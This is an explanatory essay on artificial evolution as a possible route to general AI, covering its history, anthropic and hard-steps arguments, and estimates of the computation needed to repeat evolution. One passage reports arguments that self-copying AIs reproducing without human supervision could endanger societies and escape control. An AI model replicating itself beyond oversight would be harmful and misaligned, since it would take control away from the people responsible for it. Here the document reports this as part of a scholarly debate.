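# Artificial evolution as a route to artificial general intelligence

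## What artificial evolution is and what is claimed for it

Artificial evolution is a computer or hardware process that repeatedly copies candidates with changes and keeps those that score or survive best. The candidates can be strings of symbols, programs, electronic circuits or neural networks (simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths determine the network's behaviour). Researchers have experimented with it since the 1950s, mostly to optimise engineering designs. From the start, a minority has aimed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. They reason that natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, so a much faster artificial version might produce AGI. People might then own a system that nobody had designed or could explain.

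Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) point out in *Digital Genesis* that Darwin's argument seems to apply to anything with variation, differential reproduction and inheritance: individuals differ, some leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble their originals. These conditions don't require cells or DNA, so numbers in a computer's memory can meet them.

### The loop, worked by hand

The whole process fits in one equation, which appears early in *An Introduction to Evolutionary Computation* (2011), a chapter that reprints two surveys from the 1990s:

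$$x[t+1] = s(v(x[t]))$$

Here $x[t]$ is the population at step $t$, $v$ is random variation and $s$ is selection. Vary the population, select from the result, repeat.

For example, a simple evolutionary algorithm might evolve strings of ten bits, scoring each by its number of ones. It starts with four random strings. In each round, it keeps the two with the highest scores as parents. It cuts both parents at the same random place and swaps their tails to make two children (crossover), then flips one randomly chosen bit in each child (mutation). The parents and children form the next population.

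| Generation | String | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A: 0110100100 | random | 4 |
| 0 | B: 1011001010 | random | 5 |
| 0 | C: 0001010001 | random | 3 |
| 0 | D: 1100111001 | random | 6 |
| 1 | B: 1011001010 | kept | 5 |
| 1 | D: 1100111001 | kept | 6 |
| 1 | E: 1111011001 | first five bits of B, last five of D; bit 2 flipped | 7 |
| 1 | F: 0100101010 | first five bits of D, last five of B; bit 1 flipped | 4 |
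| 2 | D: 1100111001 | kept | 6 |
| 2 | E: 1111011001 | kept | 7 |
| 2 | G: 1110111011 | first three bits of E, last seven of D; bit 9 flipped | 8 |
| 2 | H: 1101011101 | first three bits of D, last seven of E; bit 8 flipped | 7 |

After eight of the 1,024 possible strings have been scored, the average score has risen from 4.5 to 5.5 to 7, and the best from 6 to 8. The mutation in F was harmful, and F left no descendants. String A, the only one with a 1 in the eighth place, was eliminated in the first round. Crossover among the survivors could never have restored that 1, but a lucky mutation in H did.

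In the field's vocabulary, the string is the genome, the description that the process copies and changes. The phenotype is the working system built from the genome. In the example the two are the same, but when researchers evolve a robot's controller, the genome may be a list of connection strengths and the phenotype a network that steers the robot. The rule "count the ones" is the fitness function, which scores candidates and so determines which ones the process copies. Running one candidate long enough to score it is an evaluation, and a full round of variation, evaluation and selection is a generation.

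Many real systems select parents at random, giving each candidate a chance of reproducing in proportion to its score. David Fogel, in one of the reprinted surveys, ran the same ones-counting problem this way with 100 bits and 100 parents, and the population converged rapidly on strings made entirely of ones, out of about $10^{30}$ possibilities. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the problem has two features that intelligence lacks. Each bit adds to the score independently of the others, so almost any partial progress raises the score, and whoever wrote the fitness function already knew the answer.

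### Written, trained or evolved

There are broadly three ways to get a working system, and they differ in how much a person settles beforehand.

| Method | Fixed at the start | Found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | every instruction | nothing, outside the programmer's head |
| Training by gradient descent | the network's layout, the data, the measure of error | the values of the parameters |
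| Evolving | the form of the genome, the ways it can vary, the fitness function or environment | anything the genome can express, possibly including the layout and the rules for learning |

Gradient descent computes how each parameter affects the error and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that reduces it. This requires an error measure with usable slopes. Evolution needs only a score for each candidate, or just for some candidates to survive and others not. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel, in the other reprinted survey, count these modest requirements among evolution's main strengths. But a score is less informative than a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter. A score is a single number for the whole candidate, so it doesn't show which parts were good.

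The methods can also be combined. For example, a designer can evolve the layout of a network and train its parameters by gradient descent. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes a long shift away from the top row of the table. Researchers in computer vision first tried to program vision by hand. They then hand-coded features such as edge detectors and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from about 2012 they trained entire systems from data. Clune expects the same to happen to the parts that people still design, including the learning algorithms.

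### From Turing to Holland

Alan Turing proposed evolution as a way to search for intelligent machines in a 1948 report. The director of his laboratory, a grandson of Charles Darwin, dismissed the report as a "schoolboy essay", according to Taylor and colleagues. The better-known version of the proposal is in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), where Turing considered how much work the programming would take. A program able to pass for a person in conversation might need up to a billion binary digits. Sixty programmers working at his own pace of a thousand digits a day would need fifty years to write it. He suggested programming something like a child's mind instead and educating it.

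Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. In his comparison with evolution, the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the process would be "more expeditious than evolution" because survival is a slow way to measure advantages and an intelligent experimenter can do better. An experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can also think of a change likely to fix it, whereas mutations in nature are random. Neither reason depends on fast hardware. Turing tried to teach one such machine but did not consider the results a success.

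In the late 1940s John von Neumann, the mathematician behind the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, worked on the related question of how complicated machines could evolve from simpler ones. He designed a self-reproducing machine on paper but died in 1957 without running it. In the spring of 1953, Nils Aall Barricelli, a visitor to the Institute, used von Neumann's computer to run the first substantial experiments in artificial evolution.

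Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) rebuilt these experiments in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. Barricelli's world was a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a whole number, on a machine with about five kilobytes of memory. At every step, each number copied itself as many cells away as its value, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. When two numbers landed on the same cell, a rule that Barricelli called a norm either replaced them with a changed number, such as their sum, or deleted both. The numbers thus reproduced and mutated, but Barricelli concluded in *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (published in Italian in 1954 and in English in 2026) that the Darwinian principle alone could not explain how a process like biological evolution gets started.

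His remedy was to make each number's reproduction depend on other numbers. A number that landed where a different number had been one step earlier now made a second copy, at a distance set by that other number's value. Groups of numbers then appeared that could reproduce only as a group. Some repaired damage to themselves, some exchanged segments, and some were parasites that could multiply only beside a host. Worlds with different norms in different patches stayed active for longer than worlds with one norm throughout, which stopped producing anything new.

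Nobody scored the patterns in those runs; the ones that copied themselves persisted, and the rest vanished. Barricelli later added a contest. When two of his organisms competed for the same space, the program used their numbers as strategies for a simple game called Tac Tix, and the winner reproduced. Play improved over the generations. Ashford and colleagues say this was probably the first experiment in evolutionary computation.

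In the 1960s three groups independently developed practical methods of artificial evolution. In Berlin, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel started in 1964 with a jointed plate in a wind tunnel, looking for the shape with the least drag. Their early scheme kept the better of one parent and one offspring, and it grew into a family of methods called evolution strategies. In San Diego, Lawrence Fogel wanted to create artificial intelligence. He held that intelligent behaviour requires predicting one's surroundings and turning the prediction into a response that serves a goal. Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965), in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, therefore evolved finite-state machines, simple devices that read one symbol at a time, emit another and move to a new internal state. A random mutation of the parent machine produced an offspring, both were scored on the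 same recorded history, and the higher scorer became the next parent.

John Holland, at the University of Michigan, came to the subject in 1953, when he chanced on R. A. Fisher's book on the genetics of natural selection in the mathematics library. In the mid-1960s he devised genetic algorithms, which rely mainly on crossover and treat mutation as a background source of variety. He wrote that evolution removes the hurdle of "specifying in advance all the features of a problem". Few people noticed his work. *Artificial Evolution*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, reports that his 1975 book sold 2,500 copies before its reissue in 1992. Until the mid-1980s most work in the field was on optimisation. The artificial life movement, which held its first workshop in 1987, revived Barricelli's ambition.

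### Three claims

The case for artificial evolution as a route to AGI rests on three claims, about speed, sufficiency and control.

Proponents claim that computers can run through generations far faster than living things do. Fogel and his colleagues wrote of "fast-time evolution" in 1965. More recently, the forum post *Evolution is dumb and slow right* argued that artificial life could send code across the planet within seconds, while a cell has to pass bulky DNA to a neighbour. Copying code is fast, but candidates must also be evaluated, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on what the fitness function has to measure. If scoring a candidate takes one second, and there are enough processors to score the whole population at once, 86,400 generations fit in a day. If a candidate needs a twenty-year upbringing before anyone can judge its intelligence, a simulation running a thousand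 times faster than life gets through about one generation a week.

Sufficiency is the claim that evolved systems of brain-like complexity could reach general intelligence. Its main support is that evolution has done it once, which Clune calls an existence proof, though he adds that nature used "unfathomable amounts of computation". A more modest claim, which has many more defenders and is easily confused with sufficiency, is that evolution can find surprising and effective solutions that often elude human designers. Miikkulainen (2025) promised this when announcing the textbook *Neuroevolution*, but a method can find such solutions and still never produce a general mind. One reason to doubt sufficiency, which goes back to Barricelli's uniform worlds, is that many digital systems show a burst of interesting activity and then stop producing anything qualitatively new. Taylor and colleagues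 infer that variation, differential reproduction and inheritance are not enough to sustain novelty.

The claim about control is that people lose control over the structure of what evolves. It conflates three things, and the evidence bears on each differently.

A system is *unspecified* if nobody wrote its structure. Artificial evolution inherently produces unspecified systems. For example, nobody chose string G in the table above, although it is easy to see why it scored well.

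A system is *opaque* if nobody can explain how it works. Evolved systems are not necessarily opaque, and someone has to check each case, but there are reasons to expect opacity. Selection acts only on behaviour, so it does not favour a tidy genome over a tangled one that performs equally well. David Fogel notes that in natural systems a single gene may affect many traits and a single trait may depend on many genes. The computer designer Danny Hillis evolved programs that sorted numbers far more efficiently than any he could write. Although he could see every line of them, he cites them in an interview for Web of Stories to illustrate how people could evolve an artificial intelligence "without really quite understanding how it works".

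Selection is *unsteered* if nobody decides what survives. The toy example was steered, because somebody chose to count ones, but in Barricelli's first worlds nobody did more than set the rules of copying and collision. The gravest warnings are about unsteered selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI, is sceptical of some Darwinian warnings but accepts that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. The forum post *Deconfusing AI and evolution* goes further, arguing that evolutionary feedback would make fully autonomous AI impossible to control at all. Both arguments are about systems that already copy themselves in the world, so they do not carry over to a laboratory run in which a researcher writes the fitness function and can stop the program.

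Today's leading AI models, which developers train mainly by gradient descent, also contain structure that nobody wrote. Turing expected that the teacher of any learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. Hillis says the same of trained neural networks. Unspecified structure is therefore not unique to evolution, and opacity counts against evolution only if evolved systems turn out harder to explain than trained ones. Unsteered selection does distinguish evolution from gradient descent, which cannot take a step until somebody supplies a measure of error. Selection can start wherever things copy themselves with variations and there is not room for all the copies.

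## The argument from human evolution to machine intelligence

Inferring the sufficiency claim from the evolution of human intelligence requires further premises, which are easy to overlook because that evolution is so well established.

### Birds, aeroplanes and two premises

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence with flight. In a 1976 passage quoted by Shulman and Bostrom (2012) in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, he wrote that birds, bats and insects had shown heavier-than-air flight to be possible before people mastered it. He thought evolved minds should give people similar confidence that they could produce intelligence "in short order". Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, conceded that human performance in most areas seemed as elusive as it had thirty years earlier. His remedy was about a million times more processing power.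 A reader, replying in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), doubted that the ideas of the day would suffice even with a billion times more, and the existence of evolved minds doesn't show whether engineers understand intelligence well enough to copy it.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a sceptic, before the aeroplane was invented, who points out that evolution took billions of generations to produce birds. The sceptic argues that engineers might therefore have to breed flying machines too, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. The article's data on engines count against the sceptic, because the way to forecast flight was to ask when engines would match bird muscle in power for their weight. Since people designed the aeroplane, the comparison supports the view that engineers can solve problems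 that evolution has solved, but it doesn't support evolving the solution.

The philosopher David Chalmers reduced the reasoning to two premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put them roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and nonmiraculously.
2. If evolution did that, people can produce human-level AI before long.

Chalmers concludes that there will be human-level AI before long, by which he means within centuries, unless a disaster or a deliberate choice prevents it. His second premise rests on the same hope Turing had, that intelligent experimenters would be much faster than blind evolution.

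Chalmers lists ways to resist the argument, among them that evolution may have needed "an enormous amount of luck". The phrase "mechanically and nonmiraculously" is meant to answer such objections, because anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky must now reject the first premise. This makes the argument tidier but the first premise much less secure than it looks, since fossils and genes show that people evolved but not that it happened without extraordinary luck.

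### Two arguments that share a weak point

Shulman and Bostrom make the role of luck explicit in a separate premise: if evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. They then distinguish two arguments that depend on this premise.

| | From problem difficulty | From evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| What else it assumes | What was non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers, and they will probably do it before too long | Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the selection that produced people |
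| What follows | Engineers will build human-level machine intelligence, by whatever method | Artificial evolution will produce human-level intelligence |

The argument from problem difficulty relies on optimism about what engineers can do, which needs support from evidence other than evolution. Too much optimism makes the evidence from evolution irrelevant, since engineers who can solve problems that blind search can't solve don't need to know that blind search produced intelligence. Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms is about artificial evolution, and it requires far more computing power than any machine had in 2012.

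Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme cases that bear on the shared premise. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life get there. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that human-level brains evolve on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. In either case, every civilisation that looks into its own origins will find that evolution produced it, so this finding is very little help in estimating how likely intelligence was to evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only outcomes containing observers can be observed.

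*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) discusses an objection to this reasoning that Whitmire raised about the origin of life, where the same issue arises. The standard reasoning assigns life on Earth a probability of 1 whether or not life starts easily, because we are here. Whitmire replies that old evidence is still evidence, just as many heads in a row still count against a coin's being fair after the coin has landed. This is right about coins, but someone watching a coin would also have been around to see tails, whereas nobody would have been around to record that life on Earth had failed to start.

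### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers of probability dispute how much a reasoner should infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading answers with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

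The *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA) tells you to treat yourself as one observer picked at random from your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Here this is everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails.

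Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with many observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so it starts out a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning your room number then cancels this factor exactly.

| Probability of heads | Before seeing the room number | After |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

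The two rules disagree far more about the evolution of intelligence. Suppose someone initially considers Hard and Non-hard Intelligence equally likely. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the odds stay even, because all members would find that they had evolved whichever hypothesis is true. Under SIA, Non-hard Intelligence becomes $10^{1000}$ times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because it would produce that many times as many observers like us. If biologists then found evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the odds against Hard Intelligence would still be $10^{976}$ to one.

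SIA rescues the shared premise, but many will not want to accept its consequences. It settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Under SIA, anyone who gives even the slightest credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must also be certain that they live in one. Nor does SIA favour the easiest possible evolution, since if intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few observers would find that theirs had taken 4.5 billion years. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SIA intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though nowhere near as rare as in Hard Intelligence.

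The dispute is still open. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a rule that gives a result between these two. Their reasoner, Alice, takes into account both that someone with exactly her memories exists and that she is that person. If the universe contains $M$ observers, the chance that one of them is exactly Alice grows in proportion to $M$, and the chance of being that one among them all is $1/M$. The two factors cancel, leaving only the chance that there are any observers at all:

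$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Here $N$ is the number of planets suitable for life and $p$ is the chance that observers arise on any one of them. Alice's existence therefore counts only against values of $p$ well below $1/N$. It counts against Hard Intelligence unless the universe has something like $10^{1000}$ suitable planets. But in a universe with trillions of suitable planets, it would not count against odds of one in a billion per planet, and with those odds a single attempt to repeat evolution on a computer would almost certainly fail.

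### Minds that evolved separately

Without SIA, the argument that intelligence is not very hard to evolve needs evidence that selection effects could not have produced. Observers will always find that every step necessary for their existence happened at least once among their ancestors, but selection effects do not guarantee that any step happened twice or in another branch of the tree of life. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same ability, is therefore evidence that the ability is not very hard to evolve.

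The octopus is the most striking example. Its last common ancestor with people lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, along with memory, visual communication and tool use. The line leading to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without prior training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number.

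These cases make it unlikely that the route from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain contains an enormous barrier. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the route, for several reasons Shulman and Bostrom discuss.

One objection is that animal intelligence may not scale. Chess programs beat people at chess, but their methods don't transfer easily to other tasks, and whatever an octopus brain does may be just as hard to extend. Another is that luck in a common ancestor benefits all its descendants. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. The ancestor that octopuses share with people also had neurons, which may have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. Lineages can also share a stroke of luck long after they separate. If large brains spread on land only because an asteroid had removed the dinosaurs,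 then crows and elephants owe their intelligence to the same accident as people do, though this explanation is harder to apply to octopuses.

Finally, no other lineage is known to have reached human-level intelligence. This might be because there is a barrier above the level of crows and elephants, or only because the first species to reach human level prevents others from following. Humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user, and all other hominins are extinct. A civilisation that looked for rivals would then usually find none, even if human-level intelligence were fairly easy to evolve from an ape.

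### Hard steps and locked doors

Dates in the evolutionary record provide further evidence, some of it unfavourable. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that people had appeared about halfway through the roughly ten billion years he allowed for life on Earth. The pace of evolution has no obvious connection to the lifetime of the Sun, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence typically took about that long to evolve. If it typically took much less time, people should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it typically takes far longer, and that Earth was lucky. Observers on lucky planets must appear before their sun makes the planet uninhabitable, and they usually appear not long before.

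Carter suggested that the delay came from a few hard steps. Intelligence requires these developments, but his later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes them as "against the odds within the allowed time". His original candidates were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with an example about picking locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost every attempt fails, and we hear only about the successes. In a typical success, the times might be 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but the other three look alike, and a lock that took a million years on average would look the same as those three. We therefore cannot tell from a success how hard the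 hard steps were.

It does, however, contain information about how many there were. The chance of completing $n$ hard steps within a time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. Among planets that complete them all within the habitable period $t_0$, the share that finish by an earlier time $t_e$ is therefore

$$\left(\frac{t_e}{t_0}\right)^n$$

More recent estimates suggest Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years. If humans took 4.4 billion years to appear out of an available 5.5 billion, the ratio is 0.8.

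| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

The dates are consistent with a handful of hard steps but not with a hundred. The model also implies that the steps were spread fairly evenly over time, so they are unlikely to have clustered recently. If there were seven steps and the last was the evolution of the human brain, the chance that any of the other six fell within the 6 million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees is under 1%.

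One late step is still possible, however, and it would be the most important one for AI. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how it could go unnoticed in an otherwise smooth record. Selection gradually improves some easy parts of the brain, which work with a crude module for some general task. Then, by luck, a far better module appears, replaces the crude one, and works with everything already there. Shulman and Bostrom mention a kind of luck that could not be detected from the dates at all. Perhaps nervous systems evolve readily, but the first design to appear takes over the planet, and few designs can scale up to human intelligence. Observers would then arise only on planets with a suitable design, where the timetable would look ordinary.

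### Were there any hard steps?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question whether the model is needed. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each apparently happened once, which people have taken as a sign of improbability, but Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations.

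A trait may appear to have evolved only once because the first lineage to evolve it prevented others from doing so, by occupying the niche or changing the environment. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began. Or the trait may have evolved several times, with all but one origin lost from the record. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthetic organelles directly from bacteria only once, over a billion years ago, until they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something very similar around 100 million years ago. The lineage has three known species, and if it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know of a second case.

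Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason why people should have taken so long to evolve. Mills and colleagues think geologists can easily supply one. People need at least 53% to 59% of the present level of oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of Earth's history. On this account, people evolved late because there was too little oxygen earlier, not because intelligence was improbable.

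Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and their alternative is open to the objection that the rise of oxygen may itself have been a fluke. They propose to test their alternative by looking at the atmospheres of other planets. If there are no hard steps, signs of oxygen-rich biospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

The outcome of this debate has limited bearing on artificial evolution, because researchers who evolve neural networks don't have to reinvent photosynthesis or the complex cell. Four of the five candidate hard steps could therefore have been extremely improbable without making the task any harder. Similarly, if a lack of oxygen held life back for billions of years, those years are a poor measure of how long the search for intelligence took. The relevant question is whether the evolution of the brain included a hard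 step. The best evidence on that is still the octopus and the crow, but the gap between their intelligence and that of humans remains unexplored.

### From possibility to cost

If evolution was lucky, anyone who wants to repeat it may have to pay for the luck in extra computation. How much extra depends on the number of hard steps. Suppose that only one suitable planet in $10^{20}$ produces a civilisation within ten billion years. Simulating planets until one succeeds would multiply the cost by $10^{20}$. But the chance of success rises as the $n$th power of time, so running a single simulated planet for longer is much cheaper. It multiplies the cost by roughly $10^{20/n}$:

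| Hard steps | Extra computation |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{20}$ times |
| 2 | $10^{10}$ times |
| 10 | 100 times |

With ten steps, even one-in-$10^{20}$ luck adds only a factor of about a hundred. This is reassuring only if the starting figure is about right, and we cannot confirm that from the evolutionary record, because planets where intelligence evolved would look the same whether a step typically takes ten billion years or ten trillion. The calculation also assumes that a longer run can always recover from a bad start. If the first nervous system to appear determines whether intelligence can evolve, extra time won't help and the experimenter has to start again.

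Still, if brains are mechanisms that arose by variation and selection, and computers can reproduce what those mechanisms do, then human-level AI is possible and an evolutionary process can find it, even if it succeeds on only one planet in $10^{1000}$. Shulman and Bostrom go somewhat further. They think the evolutionary record should raise confidence that human-level AI is feasible, because it rules out many particular ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve. They still doubt that the argument from evolutionary algorithms succeeds, because of the computation it requires. The evolutionary record also gives no date for human-level AI, since that depends on how quickly computers and engineers improve.

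## Estimates of the computation needed to repeat evolution

Repeating evolution on a computer would mean simulating an enormous number of animals, and several researchers have estimated how much computation this would take. Their estimates use two units that are easy to confuse. FLOP measures the total number of arithmetic operations, while FLOPS measures operations per second. A computer running at 10 FLOPS for one minute performs 600 FLOP.

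### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than organisms. Evaluation usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm, and evaluating a candidate's intelligence would plausibly require simulating its brain as it develops, learns and thinks. If so, the estimate can leave out organisms without brains, which are the majority. There are about $5 \times 10^{30}$ bacteria and other prokaryotes in the world, but only $10^{19}$ insects.

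The estimate assumes that every insect has the $10^5$ neurons of a fruit fly, although most small insects may have only a few thousand. This gives $10^{24}$ insect neurons. Multiplying by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (tiny crustaceans) gives $10^{25}$. Humans add little to the total. Before agriculture there were fewer than $10^7$ people, with under $10^{11}$ neurons each, so they had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

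To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must run each neuron a billion times faster than life. If one neuron in real time takes $c$ FLOPS, the machine needs

$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c = 10^{34}\,c \ \text{FLOPS}$$

The value of $c$ depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A year has about $3 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the totals for a one-year run are:

| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed | Total FLOP |
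|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons simulated as units | 1 to 10 | $10^{34}$ to $10^{35}$ FLOPS | $3 \times 10^{41}$ to $3 \times 10^{42}$ |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | $10^{37}$ FLOPS | $3 \times 10^{44}$ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour (the Hodgkin-Huxley model) | 1.2 million | $10^{40}$ FLOPS | $4 \times 10^{47}$ |
| Each neuron divided into many compartments | $10^9$ to $10^{10}$ | $10^{43}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOPS | $3 \times 10^{50}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ |

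Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating evolution would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ FLOPS. The upper bound agrees with their inputs, but the lower bound is a thousand times too low. It would be right only if simulating a neuron took one operation every 17 minutes.

Correcting the slip strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's claim that a century of progress would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at $10^{16}$ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were gaining a factor of ten every 6.7 years. A century at that pace leads to about $10^{31}$ FLOPS, which is the low end of the published estimate. The corrected figure is a thousand times higher, so a century would clearly not be enough.

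A longer run would lower the computing speed required but not the total computation. Developers also have little reason to attempt one, since Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who wanted to forecast when AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation that developers could afford with six guesses, taken from biology, at how much they would need. The most demanding was the evolution anchor, the computation done by all nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation, which has two factors:

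$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP per second} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The first is the time since animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years, rounded to a power of ten. The second is based on nematodes, a group of small worms, of which between $10^{20}$ and $10^{22}$ are alive today. Cotra uses a population of $10^{21}$ and assumes that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOPS. She also assumes that our average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode does, and that their average population was about as large as that of nematodes today.

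This leaves out every other animal, but she thinks large brains make little difference to the total. Seven billion people at $10^{15}$ FLOPS each come to $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPS, slightly less than the worms, and for nearly all of evolutionary history there were far fewer people or none.

Cotra's total is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, $3 \times 10^{41}$, but the agreement depends on how much computation each neuron is assumed to need. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so 10,000 FLOPS per worm is about 33 per neuron, close to the lowest figure in the table. If each neuron took 1,000 FLOPS, Cotra's total would be thirty times higher. Nobody knows which figure is right. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, note that estimates for the human brain run from $10^{12}$ to $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPS, a spread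 of more than nine orders of magnitude.

### Starting from sunlight

The researcher Ege Erdil proposed treating the whole Earth as a computer with a limited supply of energy, instead of counting animals. Ahuja and Schmidt describe the steps. The Earth's energy budget is about $4 \times 10^{24}$ joules a year. In physics, Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At a temperature close to that of deep space, this budget would allow $10^{47}$ erasures a year. Erdil then greatly reduced this figure because one operation probably takes hundreds of erasures, real systems use far more energy than the physical minimum, most of the energy does nothing for evolution, and the Earth is a hundred times warmer than the calculation assumed. That left about $10^{36}$ FLOP a year, or $10^{45}$ over a billion years.

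Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of a human being. They reasoned that the average joule reaching the Earth must yield less computation than the average joule a person consumes. Their upper bound was $1.7 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP using the energy budget of the whole body and $6 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP using that of the brain alone. Their best guesses were much lower, at about $2 \times 10^{37}$ and $9 \times 10^{37}$ FLOP respectively.

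The bounds depend on a guess about how much of the energy counts, not only on physics. A brain that runs on 20 watts and performs $10^{15}$ FLOPS performs $5 \times 10^{13}$ operations per joule. At that efficiency, all the energy in the Earth's budget over a billion years would have powered $2 \times 10^{47}$ FLOP. The lower bounds therefore hold only if less than a millionth of the energy went into anything like computation. This may well be true, since most sunlight warms rock and water, but saying so requires a judgment about animals, and the method's appeal was that it avoided such judgments. The work was also a two-month, part-time project, and the forum post announcing it calls it a draft that may not be fully checked.

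### Does the world need simulating too?

All of these figures except Erdil's are meant to cover only nervous systems. Sempere objects that neurons fire in response to stimuli, so a simulation of them must also include whatever stimulates them. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, for example, needed a Go board as well as a network. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, adds that simulated brains would need bodies to sense and act.

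The amount of computation that simulating the environment would add is very uncertain. Sempere suggests the video game Minecraft, which needs about $5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPS, as an example of a world that takes little computation, and a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere as one that takes a lot. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for Minecraft, or for an existing simulation of the atmosphere, for all of Cotra's $10^{16}$ seconds would add between $5 \times 10^{27}$ and $4 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, which is negligible compared with $10^{41}$ FLOP.

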